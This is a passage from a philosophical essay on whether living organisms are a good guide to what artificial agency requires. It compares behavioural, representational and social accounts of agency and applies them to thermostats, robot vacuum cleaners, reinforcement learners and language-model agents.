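# Whether biological agency is a good guide to what artificial agency requires

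## The inference from animals to machines

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, and agency is the capacity to do so. A cat that waits by a mouse hole and moves when the mouse moves is an agent, but a grain of sand that a current rolls along the seabed is not, however much it moves. Philosophers and biologists have long discussed agency in people and animals, and computer scientists use the same word for robots and programs. The old question of what a system needs in order to act therefore now applies to machines as well as animals, which raises the further question of whether living agents are a good guide to the answer.

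Nearly everyone who writes about agency starts with living things. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes them as the primary examples of agents, and says the label is less controversial the more highly organised the organism is. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) goes further and reserves full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably only organisms do.

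In human beings and other mammals, the most familiar organisms, agency occurs alongside brains, phenomenal experience and representations. Phenomenal experience (or phenomenal consciousness) is the felt side of mental life. When a woman has not eaten for a day, her blood sugar falls and she goes looking for food, but the hunger also feels like something to her. Representations are inner states that stand for something, can be wrong about it, and guide behaviour. Someone who believes that her keys are in the drawer will go to the drawer even if they are in her coat.

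Many people argue that because every known agent feels, represents its surroundings and has a brain, an artificial agent would need to have these features too. This is partly habit. Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter*, points out that people use themselves as the template when they credit other things with minds. But the argument also follows a respectable method. According to Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, philosophers and scientists who study action by default pick the systems that are most clearly agents, find out how they work inside, and extrapolate to agency in general.

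The method has failed at least once. Philosophers who began with healthy adult humans concluded that action requires reason and that reason requires language, which excludes cats and infants. Wong calls this view chauvinism, and it has recently drawn heavy criticism. These philosophers described their examples correctly but mistook a fact about one kind of agent for a fact about all agents.

### The sample argument

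That mistake suggests a general objection, the sample argument, which goes as follows.

1. Every undisputed agent is an organism, and all known organisms descend from a common ancestor.
2. Relatives can share a feature because they inherited it, whether or not agency depends on it.
3. So the presence of a feature in every undisputed agent does not show that agency requires the feature.

This conclusion is only about what the examples can prove. Agency may still require experience, or a brain, for some other reason.

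Biologists have the same difficulty with life itself, which Cleland (2019) discusses as the "N = 1 problem" in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*. All life on Earth descends from one ancestor, so biologists have only one example and cannot safely generalise from it to life everywhere. Cleland thinks the worry is more than a logical one, because biochemists have established that life could have differed in its molecules, and astrobiologists have explored how metabolism and reproduction might be based on elements other than carbon. Students of agency are in a harder position, because the obvious place to look for a different kind of agent is among artificial systems, and whether any of those are agents is disputed.

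Which organisms count as agents is also disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports a disagreement over whether organisms are real agents or only behave as if they were. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, doubts that flexible behaviour amounts to true agency in a creature that cannot reflect on its options. If he is right, the only known agents are human beings and perhaps a few close relatives. These share almost all their traits, which makes them a weaker basis for inferring what agency requires in machines. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* counts bacteria as agents, which makes the set of examples much more varied but means that not all known agents have brains.

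Still, defenders of the inference can reasonably reply that organisms are the best evidence anyone has about agency, and that organisms may share a feature because every agent needs what it does. Mariscal argues similarly that having only one example of life is a reason for caution but not for giving up on generalising. Some generalisations hold regardless of ancestry. As a cell grows, its surface area increases with the square of its width and its volume with the cube, which limits how large an unassisted cell can get in a given medium on any planet. All life must also resist radiation, pass on its inheritance faithfully and regulate its energy. If such problems have few solutions, the same ones will recur. Mariscal accepts a generalisation only when its justification draws on principles of evolution and not on contingent facts about life on Earth.

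A similar test would suit agency. A claim that agents need some feature should rest on what pursuing goals involves, not on which creatures pursue them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give an argument that roughly meets this test. They argue that a system can go on adjusting if it can compare what it expected with what happened, and that without this ability it will solve its problems only by luck or because somebody else arranged things. The argument does not refer to animals. A similar argument that agency requires phenomenal experience would have to identify something that a system without experience could not do.

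A feature may serve a function in organisms and still be unnecessary in anything made differently, a possibility that neither side discusses much. Wheels are an example of how the reasons behind animal design can fail to carry over. People use wheels everywhere, but animals do not travel on them. Physics Today's *The laws of life* gives two sorts of reason. An animal would have to evolve rotating muscles and veins, and a wheel cannot get over tall obstacles. Obstacles are as much a problem for carts as they would be for animals, and people dealt with them by building roads. But a cart has no veins, so its maker never faces the other problem. Even a sound explanation of why every animal has some feature may therefore not apply to a machine, and one has to look at what the explanation depends on.

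### What "requires" can mean

Some people who say that agency requires experience, or a brain, mean that this feature is part of the concept of an agent, just as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor. A coherent description of an agent without the feature would refute them, even if nobody could ever build such an agent.

Others claim that the laws of nature rule out an agent without feelings, even if the idea of one is coherent. A cell the size of a house, for example, is easy to imagine, but it would starve. Imagining an unfeeling agent therefore doesn't refute their claim, though finding a single real one would.

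Engineers tend to be interested in the more practical question of what it takes to build a system that is good at its job. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination but cannot specify every action along the way, so the taxi has to form its own sub-goals, and in an emergency it has no time to consult anyone. It must therefore be able to plan to do its job well. Simple agents that cannot plan are not counterexamples, since none of them could drive a taxi.

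Many arguments about AI go wrong because someone answers a claim made in one of these senses with evidence about another. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, is more careful than most. He assumes that a system can act for reasons without phenomenal consciousness because this makes for a more useful theory, but he says that whether the assumption is true is an open empirical and metaphysical question. He therefore does not treat the concept of agency as enough to settle it.

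A feature is essential to agency if a system without it would not be an agent, and contingent if agents merely happen to have it. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes that natural and artificial agents share one essential property, the ability to model the consequences of their possible actions. The proposal does not include experience or living tissue, so on this account they would be contingent.

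The usual way to tell whether one feature requires another or merely occurs with it is to look for a dissociation, a case in which the first is present without the second. Feathers and flight usually go together in birds, but bats fly without feathers, so flight does not require them. A penguin has feathers and cannot fly, which shows that feathers are not enough for flight but leaves open whether flight needs them. An agent that lacked experience, representations, or a brain would show that agency does not require the missing feature. Failure to find such an agent is weaker evidence that the feature is required, particularly if people have searched only among related organisms.

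A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a spot on a reef where it can anchor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent, if one with modest abilities. If they are right, agency does not require a nervous system. But a philosopher who thinks that action requires beliefs and intentions will deny that the larva is an agent. An example of agency without some supposed requirement persuades only people who already agree that the example is an agent.

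Leaving out the disputed features does not help either. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) base a model of agency on humans and higher animals but deliberately require neither life nor consciousness. Their reason is fair: they want to avoid excluding machines from the start. But the omission is a choice of method, and it gives sceptics who think consciousness is essential no reason to change their minds.

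### Two definitions of an agent

The disagreement over the larva reflects a wider gap between how philosophers and AI researchers define an agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes what it calls the standard theory, which owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this theory, a piece of behaviour is an action when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. Suppose a woman turns on a light because she wants to see and believes the switch will help. The light also alerts a burglar she doesn't know is in the house. Alerting him counts as her action, even though she didn't intend it, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally.

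The phrase "in the right way" is meant to rule out cases like Davidson's climber, who is holding another man on a rope and intends to let go to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental state has caused the movement he intended, but he has not acted. Philosophers have found it very hard to say in general what separates this slip from a deliberate release, and the encyclopedia treats this as the most serious problem for the theory.

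In AI the standard textbook is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent is anything one can view as taking in its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A human being has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands and a voice for actuators. A robot may have cameras and motors. A program receives keystrokes and network packets, and it acts by writing files or displaying text. Mathematically, Russell and Norvig describe the behaviour of any agent by a function

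f : P* → A

where P* is the set of possible histories of input and A the set of available actions. Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. That rule fixes f completely.

This definition doesn't mention goals. Russell and Norvig introduce them only when they ask whether an agent is rational, meaning that it chooses the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, which the designer typically supplies. The vacuum cleaner is rational if it earns one point for each clean square at each moment. If it also loses a point for every movement, the same machine does badly, because it keeps moving between two clean squares.

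The two definitions count very different things as agents. In another textbook, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) count thermostats, worms, companies and countries as agents, and judge an agent only by how it acts. Few philosophers would credit a thermostat with desires. The sensors-and-actuators definition also does not distinguish a climber who slips from one who lets go.

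Wong's explanation of the gap looks like the best one. Philosophers of action have mostly assumed that their subject, an adult human, is an agent, and have asked which of that person's movements are actions. For a machine, the first question is whether it is an agent at all. Russell and Norvig do not claim to settle that question either. They say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. So showing that a machine fits their textbook definition does not show that it is an agent in the philosopher's sense.

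The standard theory is not a neutral measure either. *Agency* (Pacherie, 2026) notes that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds. One response is to treat the theory as an account of one important kind of agency among several. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, did this at a Montreal symposium in May 2026. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that he distinguished minimal agency, which involves goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and from rational agency, which adds reflection on them. These distinctions remove some merely verbal disputes, but they leave open what each kind requires and whether a system could have the relevant sort of beliefs and desires without feeling anything.

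### Artificial candidates and four views

Reinforcement learning systems are one of the two kinds of artificial system discussed most often in these arguments. Such a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward that scores the results. Training adjusts the system toward actions that bring more total reward, so it can learn to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later, as Dung explains.

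A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers connect the model to tools and a memory, so that it selects a step, receives the result and selects another until the task is finished. Bariach describes OpenClaw, an open-source assistant from late 2025 that manages its user's email and makes restaurant reservations.

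Both easily fit the textbook definition. Whether they are agents in any stronger sense depends on which account of agency one accepts. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a spectrum of accounts, from permissive ones that judge agency by behaviour to ones on which current language models are not agents. Four views cover most of this spectrum.

- Pursuing goals outwardly is enough: a system that reliably brings about certain outcomes is an agent, whatever goes on inside it. Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), uses the name "outcome-directedness" for this pattern in behaviour.
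- An agent needs real inner representations of its goals and of how to reach them, but it need not feel anything.
- An agent needs phenomenal experience, because without it nothing the system does would count as its own pursuit of a goal.
- An agent must be alive, or at least have purposes that arise from the system itself and that no designer or user has imposed.

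## The view that pursuing goals outwardly is enough

People recognise agents by watching what they do. If a mouse runs behind a woodpile and a cat goes round to the other side, an onlooker can conclude that the cat is after the mouse without knowing anything about the cat's brain. On the most permissive view of agency, behaviour like this is enough to make the cat an agent.

Part of the view's appeal is that it does not start from human beings. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, points out that philosophers have treated the human being as the paradigm agent and have tied agency to intentionality, mental states and even morality. These requirements exclude most machines by definition. Scholars who wanted to apply the term "agent" to animals, groups and robots therefore proposed a simpler notion based on features such as flexibility and adaptivity.

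### Three criteria and a level of description

The best-known criteria of this permissive kind are the three that Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They wanted to know whether software could do good or evil, and they looked for a test of agency that would not require them to settle first whether software has a mind.

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
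- Autonomy: the system can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: the system can change the rules by which its state changes.

In symbols, suppose that a system in state s receives an input x and moves to a new state s′ by a rule δ:

s′ = δ(s, x)

A system is interactive if different inputs can send it to different states. It is autonomous if it can change state without input. It is adaptive if its history can change the rule by which it moves between states, as happens when it learns.

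Whether a system is adaptive depends on where one draws the line between its state and its rule. Floridi's example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a board position and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes one bead for each move Menace made, and after a draw or a win adds extra beads, so that losing moves gradually disappear. Someone who watches many games sees Menace's play change and will call it adaptive. But an observer who can also see into the boxes finds one fixed procedure for drawing and replacing beads, and will conclude that the beads belong to the state, that the rule never changes, and that Menace is therefore not an agent.

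Floridi and Sanders accept this result. They hold that a system is an agent only at a given "level of abstraction", a choice of which features to observe. An owner, a mechanic and an insurer can all describe the same car correctly while attending to different features. Floridi denies that this makes every description acceptable, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others. People who use a program without access to its code have good reason to choose a level at which it counts as learning.

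It is still odd for agency to depend on the level of detail at which something is described. If fixed physical laws govern the brain, a complete description of a cat's neurons would also show a changing state and an unchanging rule, and the cat would stop being an agent at that level. This counters one common objection to machine agency, that machines "only follow their program", because the same reasoning would disqualify animals.

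### A thermostat and a robot vacuum cleaner

An ordinary thermostat with a dial, set beside a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the flat it cleans, shows what each criterion demands.

The thermostat and the vacuum cleaner are both interactive. The thermostat switches the boiler on when the room cools, and the boiler then warms the room. The vacuum cleaner turns when it bumps into a chair, and it leaves the floor cleaner.

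Of the thermostat and the vacuum cleaner, only the vacuum cleaner is autonomous. In a room at a constant temperature, the thermostat stays in the same state indefinitely. The vacuum cleaner starts at ten in the morning by its own clock and moves to the next room when it has finished the last.

The thermostat is not adaptive either, because it heats the room below 20 degrees and only a person turning the dial can change that rule. The vacuum cleaner wanders on its first few runs, then follows the map it has made and revises the map when somebody moves the sofa, so its owner will consider it adaptive. But an engineer who has the code will see stored data and an unchanging program, as with the matchboxes.

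These verdicts apply only to the particular devices. A thermostat that learned when the household gets up could pass, while a vacuum cleaner that bounces off walls at random would fail. Russell and Norvig's two-square vacuum cleaner, whose rule never changes, would also fail, although it counts as an agent under their textbook definition.

The criteria therefore exclude more than some critics suppose. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi and Sanders class human beings with earthquakes, since both change their surroundings, and that "agent" then means little more than "cause". Their broadest description of an agent does have this consequence. But Floridi uses the earthquake to show that this description is too broad without the three criteria, which an earthquake does not meet because it does not learn.

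A better example of excess is a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. Floridi counts the paint as an agent at a level where one observes the vibrations and the response but not the mechanism. Yet it is hard to say what the paint is trying to do, and his three criteria do not mention goals. He thinks that a condition about goals would be easy to add and that many programs would meet it, but he leaves it out because he also wants to analyse the moral effects of groups and institutions. Anyone who thinks agency is the pursuit of goals therefore has to look elsewhere for an account of what it is to have a goal.

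### Goals as the best prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave such an account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. One can take the physical stance and reason from its materials and the laws of nature. One can take the design stance and assume that it will work as its maker intended, which is how people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. Or one can take the intentional stance, which means supposing that it has certain goals and information and predicting that it will do what is sensible given them. People who play against a chess program routinely do this. They cannot trace the currents in its circuits, so they ask which move would be good for it.

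Dennett claims that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires. In his view, whether it has them doesn't depend on any further fact about its feelings or its machinery.

The method needs a restriction, because one can describe anything in this way. A lectern stays where it is, so one could say that it wants to be there. Dennett answers that we learn nothing new from this. The method is barely more useful for the thermostat. If we say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18, we can predict that the boiler will come on, but we could predict the same from a one-line description of the switch. The method is more useful for the vacuum cleaner. If the owner assumes that its goal is to cover the floor, they can predict that it will go round a suitcase left in the hall, skip a room whose door is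 shut, and clean that room later if the door opens. They can use the same goal to predict what it will do in many arrangements of furniture, without knowing anything about the software.

The two accounts often disagree, as the following cases show.

| System | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Gain from treating it as having goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a dial | yes | no | no | almost none |
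| Mapping vacuum cleaner | yes | yes | yes, to its owner | considerable |
| Chess program that does not learn | yes | yes, while it searches for a move | no | very great |
| Vibration-sensing paint | yes | yes | yes, if one ignores the mechanism | none |

Dennett's test gives the more believable results for the paint and the chess program. Learning helps a system pursue its goals, but a system that has stopped learning can still pursue them very well.

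Dennett's critics complain that the test concerns the observer more than the system. As Symons and Abumusab note in *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024), treating a chatbot as an agent because it is convenient does not show that it would be one if nobody treated it that way. Dennett's answer to this kind of objection was to imagine Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would know how a stockbroker's fingers were going to move, but they would not see that a telephone call and a letter could both place the same order, so they would miss a pattern that is really there. If he is right, an observer has to take the intentional stance to see the pattern but does not create it, and how well the vacuum cleaner's goal predicts its route is a fact about the vacuum cleaner, whether or not anyone is observing it.

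Symons and Abumusab also worry that companies will build products that exploit people's readiness to see a person in a machine, so that people can no longer rely on common sense to tell what is an agent. This is a serious practical problem, but the intentional stance requires more than a first impression. Suppose a chatbot writes that it is looking forward to tomorrow's conversation. If it has this goal, we should be able to predict that it will take some step to make the conversation happen when something gets in the way. If it never does, the prediction fails, and by Dennett's standard the chatbot did not have the goal.

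### Agency without intelligence

Language models led Floridi (2023) to a bolder claim in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, where he argues that by building systems like ChatGPT, people have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand or reflect. A sea wave changes the world but cannot learn to change it for the better. Until recently, he says, everything that could learn to do so was an animal or something that people took for a spirit. ChatGPT improves through reinforcement learning, but in his view it handles only the statistical form of texts and never their meaning. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a Moritz College of Law notice for one of his talks, he concludes that people should stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agent it is.

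If Floridi is right that language models can act successfully without understanding, that would undermine the inference from animals to machines, since the two occur together in human beings. His evidence that ChatGPT understood nothing came largely from its blunders. In early 2023, for example, it failed to work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Language models have since become far more capable, and a system that succeeds at difficult work without understanding would be a more striking example than one that writes passable summaries. But his claim is also harder to establish now, because with fewer blunders to point to, he has to rely on his description of how the models work, and those who think the models do grasp meanings reject that description.

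Van Lier objects to the claim for a different reason. A language model produces no text until somebody prompts it, and the text is meaningful only if that person chooses the prompt well and corrects the result. So the user and the model write the text together. She borrows the philosopher Sven Nyholm's notion of collaborative agency, in which some members of a partnership act under the supervision of others. The agent that produces the text is the partnership, which includes a human who understands the text. This agency therefore still involves intelligence, even though van Lier grants that the model's part may involve no understanding.

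Van Lier's argument fitted the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits language-model agents. A user who asks an agent to sort out a month of correspondence understands the request but may not know what the agent does over the next hour, and so does not supervise each step. The user's understanding doesn't explain how the agent completes the task, just as a manager's understanding of a project doesn't explain how an employee gets it done. A weaker form of the argument survives, because the user still decides what counts as success. This matters to anyone who thinks that an agent's goals must be its own, but the permissive view does not require that.

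Van Lier herself prefers a narrower notion of agent. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, she says that some things must be "up to" an agent. An animal has to eat, but it settles when it eats and which way it goes to find food. Its behaviour follows stable patterns, but it can always depart from them. She leaves open whether language models qualify. Their mix of random and predictable output looks similar, but she asks whether they can decline to answer or begin anything unprompted. She has the same doubt about self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. Such a laboratory could be called autonomous because it runs for days without help, or just highly automated because people fixed in advance what it can try.

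### The octopus's arm

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca uses the octopus arm to argue that Floridi and Sanders's criteria count some things as agents that are not. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the arm has to bend at the right place to reach the mouth, which is hard for a limb without bones. The nerves in the arm, not the brain, control this bend. Figà-Talamanca counts the arm as interactive because it touches and tastes objects and responds to them, as autonomous because it can do so without the brain, and as adaptive because it stores patterns of movement that it has probably acquired through use.

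Nevertheless, he argues, the arm is not an agent. If a severed arm made exactly the same fetching movement, with the same nerve activity, nobody could say whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or twitching. The movement is fetching only when it belongs to an octopus that is getting something to eat. The arm lacks "functional unity", by which he means that a system both generates its own goals and pursues them. He says the same of AI. The software in a self-driving car works out a route, but this counts as driving only because someone in the car wants to get somewhere.

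Floridi and Sanders could dispute the biology. An arm that responds to touch without the brain is still responding to a stimulus, and it is partly a hypothesis that the arm itself stores what the octopus has learned. But these replies do not address the main problem, because we can easily imagine an arm that clearly meets the criteria and still seems to be part of an agent, not an agent itself.

Dennett's test handles the octopus case better. Knowing whether the octopus is hungry or frightened helps most in predicting what an arm will do next, and attributing goals to the arm itself adds little. The test therefore picks out the whole animal as the agent, as Figà-Talamanca wants. But it does not give his answer about the car. Once the passenger has named a destination, knowing more about the passenger's wishes hardly helps to predict when the car will change lanes. One has to consider what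 the car is trying to do in the traffic.

Figà-Talamanca considers a related objection, that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of running a ship. He replies that we can see what each sailor is doing even in isolation, whereas a compass does nothing purposeful without a user. But a car that swerves round a dog is more like the sailor than the compass. It still differs from the sailor because other people gave it its goals. Anyone who treats that difference as decisive holds that an agent needs purposes of its own, and a defender of the permissive view will say that this assumes what has to be proved.

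One can also reply that AI systems have a special, artificial kind of agency. Figà-Talamanca thinks this stretches the word "agency" until it means something else, and he proposes a new term, "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is a part of the surroundings that people use to get something done. AI systems are responsive because they adjust to circumstances, and contested because it is often unclear whose action the result is. The term fits quite well for a chatbot that helps somebody draft a letter, but less well for a system that carries out a long task while its user is asleep.

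### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think both sides look for agency in the wrong place. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a standing people give one another when they hold somebody answerable for what happens, rather than a property of a model or of any individual.

Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from the 1990s to show how far AI research has departed from the idea that agency involves both flexibility and accountability. They checked each for three elements of flexibility (controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react) and three of accountability (being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to). All six definitions covered control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any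 accountability, in the form of obligations between agents. Timaite and Castelle then ask whether anyone would blame a current AI agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think these questions still sound absurd, and conclude that there is little agency in AI despite plenty of talk about agents.

Timaite and Castelle are right that people differ over what counts as an agent. In one experiment they cite, some people who used a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. But such disagreement doesn't show that agency depends on what people think. People once disagreed about whether whales were fish, though whales were mammals all along. Similarly, a cat hunting in an empty barn is still hunting, even though it is answerable to nobody. Timaite and Castelle could say that whoever describes the cat as hunting is already attributing agency to it. Yet whether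 that description is true depends on what the cat does. Their view also differs from Dennett's, since he makes a system's goals depend on which predictions would succeed, whereas they make agency depend on how people actually treat one another.

Their theory works better as an account of who is responsible for an action. They have a practical reason to care about responsibility, because a company that persuades the public that its product is an agent may be able to shift blame onto the product. Floridi and Sanders's critics saw this difficulty early. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), they asked whether a program that alters itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. But we can hold the company responsible without denying that its product is an agent, just as we hold owners responsible when their dogs bite, even though dogs are agents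 by most standards.

### Degrees and kinds of agency

Symons and Abumusab argue that agency comes in degrees, and also in kinds that belong to different settings. They reject the assumption that agency is all or nothing, which underlies much of the worry about counting too many things as agents. On that assumption, if a thermostat and a person are both agents, the word does seem to have lost its use. A self-driving car may control its position and speed more finely than any human driver, and so have a great deal of one kind of agency, but have little or none of the kind needed to deal with other people. For example, when an ambulance has to get through a narrow street in Lisbon, pedestrians expect cars to come very close to the pavement or even drive onto it, but the same manoeuvre could alarm people in San Francisco.

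Symons and Abumusab apply this view to chatbots, using three conditions for minimal agency from the work of Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings. It must also be a source of activity in them, like a gliding bird that adjusts its path and unlike a drifting cloud. And it must regulate what it does according to some norm. Symons and Abumusab argue that a chatbot meets all three conditions in conversation, where it is a distinguishable speaker that shapes its replies to fit built-in rules, such as the 23 given to a chatbot called Sparrow.

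The weak step is the last one. Figà-Talamanca reports that the same third condition requires a norm that comes from within the system. Developers wrote Sparrow's rules, so the chatbot fails on his stricter reading. Treating agency as a matter of degree does not settle which reading is correct, because one has to know what agency consists of before measuring how much of it something has. It does greatly weaken the complaint about thermostats, since a thermostat can then have so little agency that nothing of interest follows. People who hold the permissive view can likewise accept bacteria, slime moulds, or robots that navigate without an internal model as agents to a modest degree.

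A harder case for the view is an agent that makes a mistake. Suppose someone puts a bookcase across a doorway overnight, and in the morning the vacuum cleaner heads straight for the doorway and stops. From the intentional stance, it wanted to reach the next room and wrongly believed that the way was open. Dennett would say that the belief consists in the whole pattern of the machine's behaviour, including what it does after it meets the bookcase. An engineer would find a map in the software that still shows a gap, and say that the machine went there because of the map. The engineer could also predict what would happen if somebody edited the map without changing the flat. An observer who knows only how the machine has behaved so far could not predict that, which is a reason to think that something inside an agent matters as well.

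## The view that agents need representations but not experience

An engineer who blames the vacuum cleaner's mistake on its map is attributing a representation to the machine. This explanation works whether or not the machine feels anything when it reaches the bookcase. Many philosophers likewise think that agency in general depends on how inner states work together to guide behaviour, regardless of what those states are made of or whether having them feels like anything.

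List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives a definition of this kind. An agent has

- representational states, or "beliefs", which depict its surroundings as it takes them to be;
- motivational states, or "desires", which depict its surroundings as it would like them to be;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of its desires and in line with its beliefs.

Functionalism defines mental states by the part they play. For example, a woman may want coffee and believe there is some in the kitchen. Her belief counts as a belief because it arose when she saw the jar in the cupboard, combines with her wish for coffee to send her to the kitchen, and will change if she finds the jar empty. A pattern of charge in a robot's memory could play the same part, so List sees no difficulty in counting robots as agents.

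The view can separate systems that the permissive view treats alike. Two vacuum cleaners might take the same route through the same flat, one by following a map and the other by playing back a list of turns that somebody worked out in advance. An onlooker cannot tell them apart until the furniture moves, but only the machine with the map has something inside it that can be wrong about where the door is. Still, the definition is very lenient as it stands, and List admits that even a thermostat might meet it. Defenders of the view therefore have to say more about which kinds of inner organisation matter.

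### Learning what an action leads to

AI researchers call systems that learn from rewards "agents", but they rarely use the word for spam filters or translation tools. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that this usage reflects a real difference between the two kinds of system.

He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action when thought governs it. Suppose a bird pecks at whatever it finds and discovers that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, so learning connects that state to pecking. From then on, according to Dretske, the state represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

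Butlin objects that this theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives a picture, gives each category a probability, receives the correct label, and adjusts its connections to make the correct answer more likely next time. Eventually some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and it leads to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its having a function doesn't make it an agent, since hearts also have functions and are not agents.

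Butlin says that AlexNet is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its training method would not account for such an effect if there were one. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect what input it gets next, and it learns to exploit this.

Q-learning, which Butlin uses as his example, was part of a system that reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

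R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that looks best there. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then moves its old estimate in the direction of the error.

Suppose a game has two rooms. In the first, the learner can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door, which earns nothing. In the second, it can open a chest worth 10 points. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects half of each error. The first time it goes through the door, it earns nothing and arrives in a room where every estimate is still 0, so its estimate for the door does not change. Opening the chest then gives an error of 10, and the estimate for the chest rises to 5. The next time it goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and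 the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the learner now prefers the door, even though going through it has never earned a point.

Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. The learner goes through the door because of what it can get afterwards, and he thinks this is enough to make it a minimal agent.

But the learner has only a number for the door, and no record of the chest on the other side. If the designers moved the prize, it would have to play many more games to correct its numbers. "Model-based" reinforcement learners also store what follows from each action, and use this to try out sequences of actions internally before choosing one. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* compares such a model to a bird's-eye view of a maze, which makes it possible to plan a route to a new goal without trial and error.

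Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search ahead in this way can act for reasons. He takes a reason to be a fact that counts in favour of an action, given one's goals. If one wants points, the fact that there is a chest behind the door is a reason to go through the door. A planner represents that fact and acts on it, while the simpler learner acts only on a number produced by that fact. If Butlin is right, machines can have an ability that philosophers once reserved for creatures with language.

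Inner simulation may be less separate from experience than Butlin's argument suggests. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* links such simulation to consciousness. If the laws of nature made the two inseparable, no agent could plan without feeling something, and the view would hold only for simpler agents. The link is still a hypothesis, and Butlin's description of how a planner chooses does not depend on it.

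Butlin's suggestion that a system has goals only if it has the right history of learning or selection raises a different problem. By extraordinary luck, an engineer could type in exactly the numbers that a trained game-playing program would have learned. The two programs would have the same inner states and play every game identically, but only the trained one would have the right history. If agency depends only on how inner states are organised, either both programs are agents or neither is. Dennett made a similar complaint about Dretske's theory. He could not see why learning must set up the connections when evolution or design could do so just as well. Dretske's requirement does have the advantage of excluding thermostats, and plants whose flowers change colour in midsummer. But a theory that required more inner structure could exclude these too, and it would count the lucky program as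 an agent, as it surely should.

### Lists of capacities

Dung describes agency by five dimensions, and a system can score high on some and low on others.

- Goal-directedness: at the lowest level, it helps to predict the system if one credits it with a goal, as with bacteria and chess engines. At a higher level, the system represents possible outcomes and their value and works out which action is best.
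- Autonomy: the system starts acting without anyone's prompting, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: it changes the world without needing somebody else to carry out its suggestions.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another in order to reach a distant goal.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons.

A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. A chatbot that waits for a prompt and returns only text lacks both autonomy and efficacy, but developers can supply much of what is missing by connecting the same model to tools. Dung treats goal-directedness as the basis of the other four. A robot that moved at random might act without prompting and affect its surroundings, but without goals it would not be an agent.

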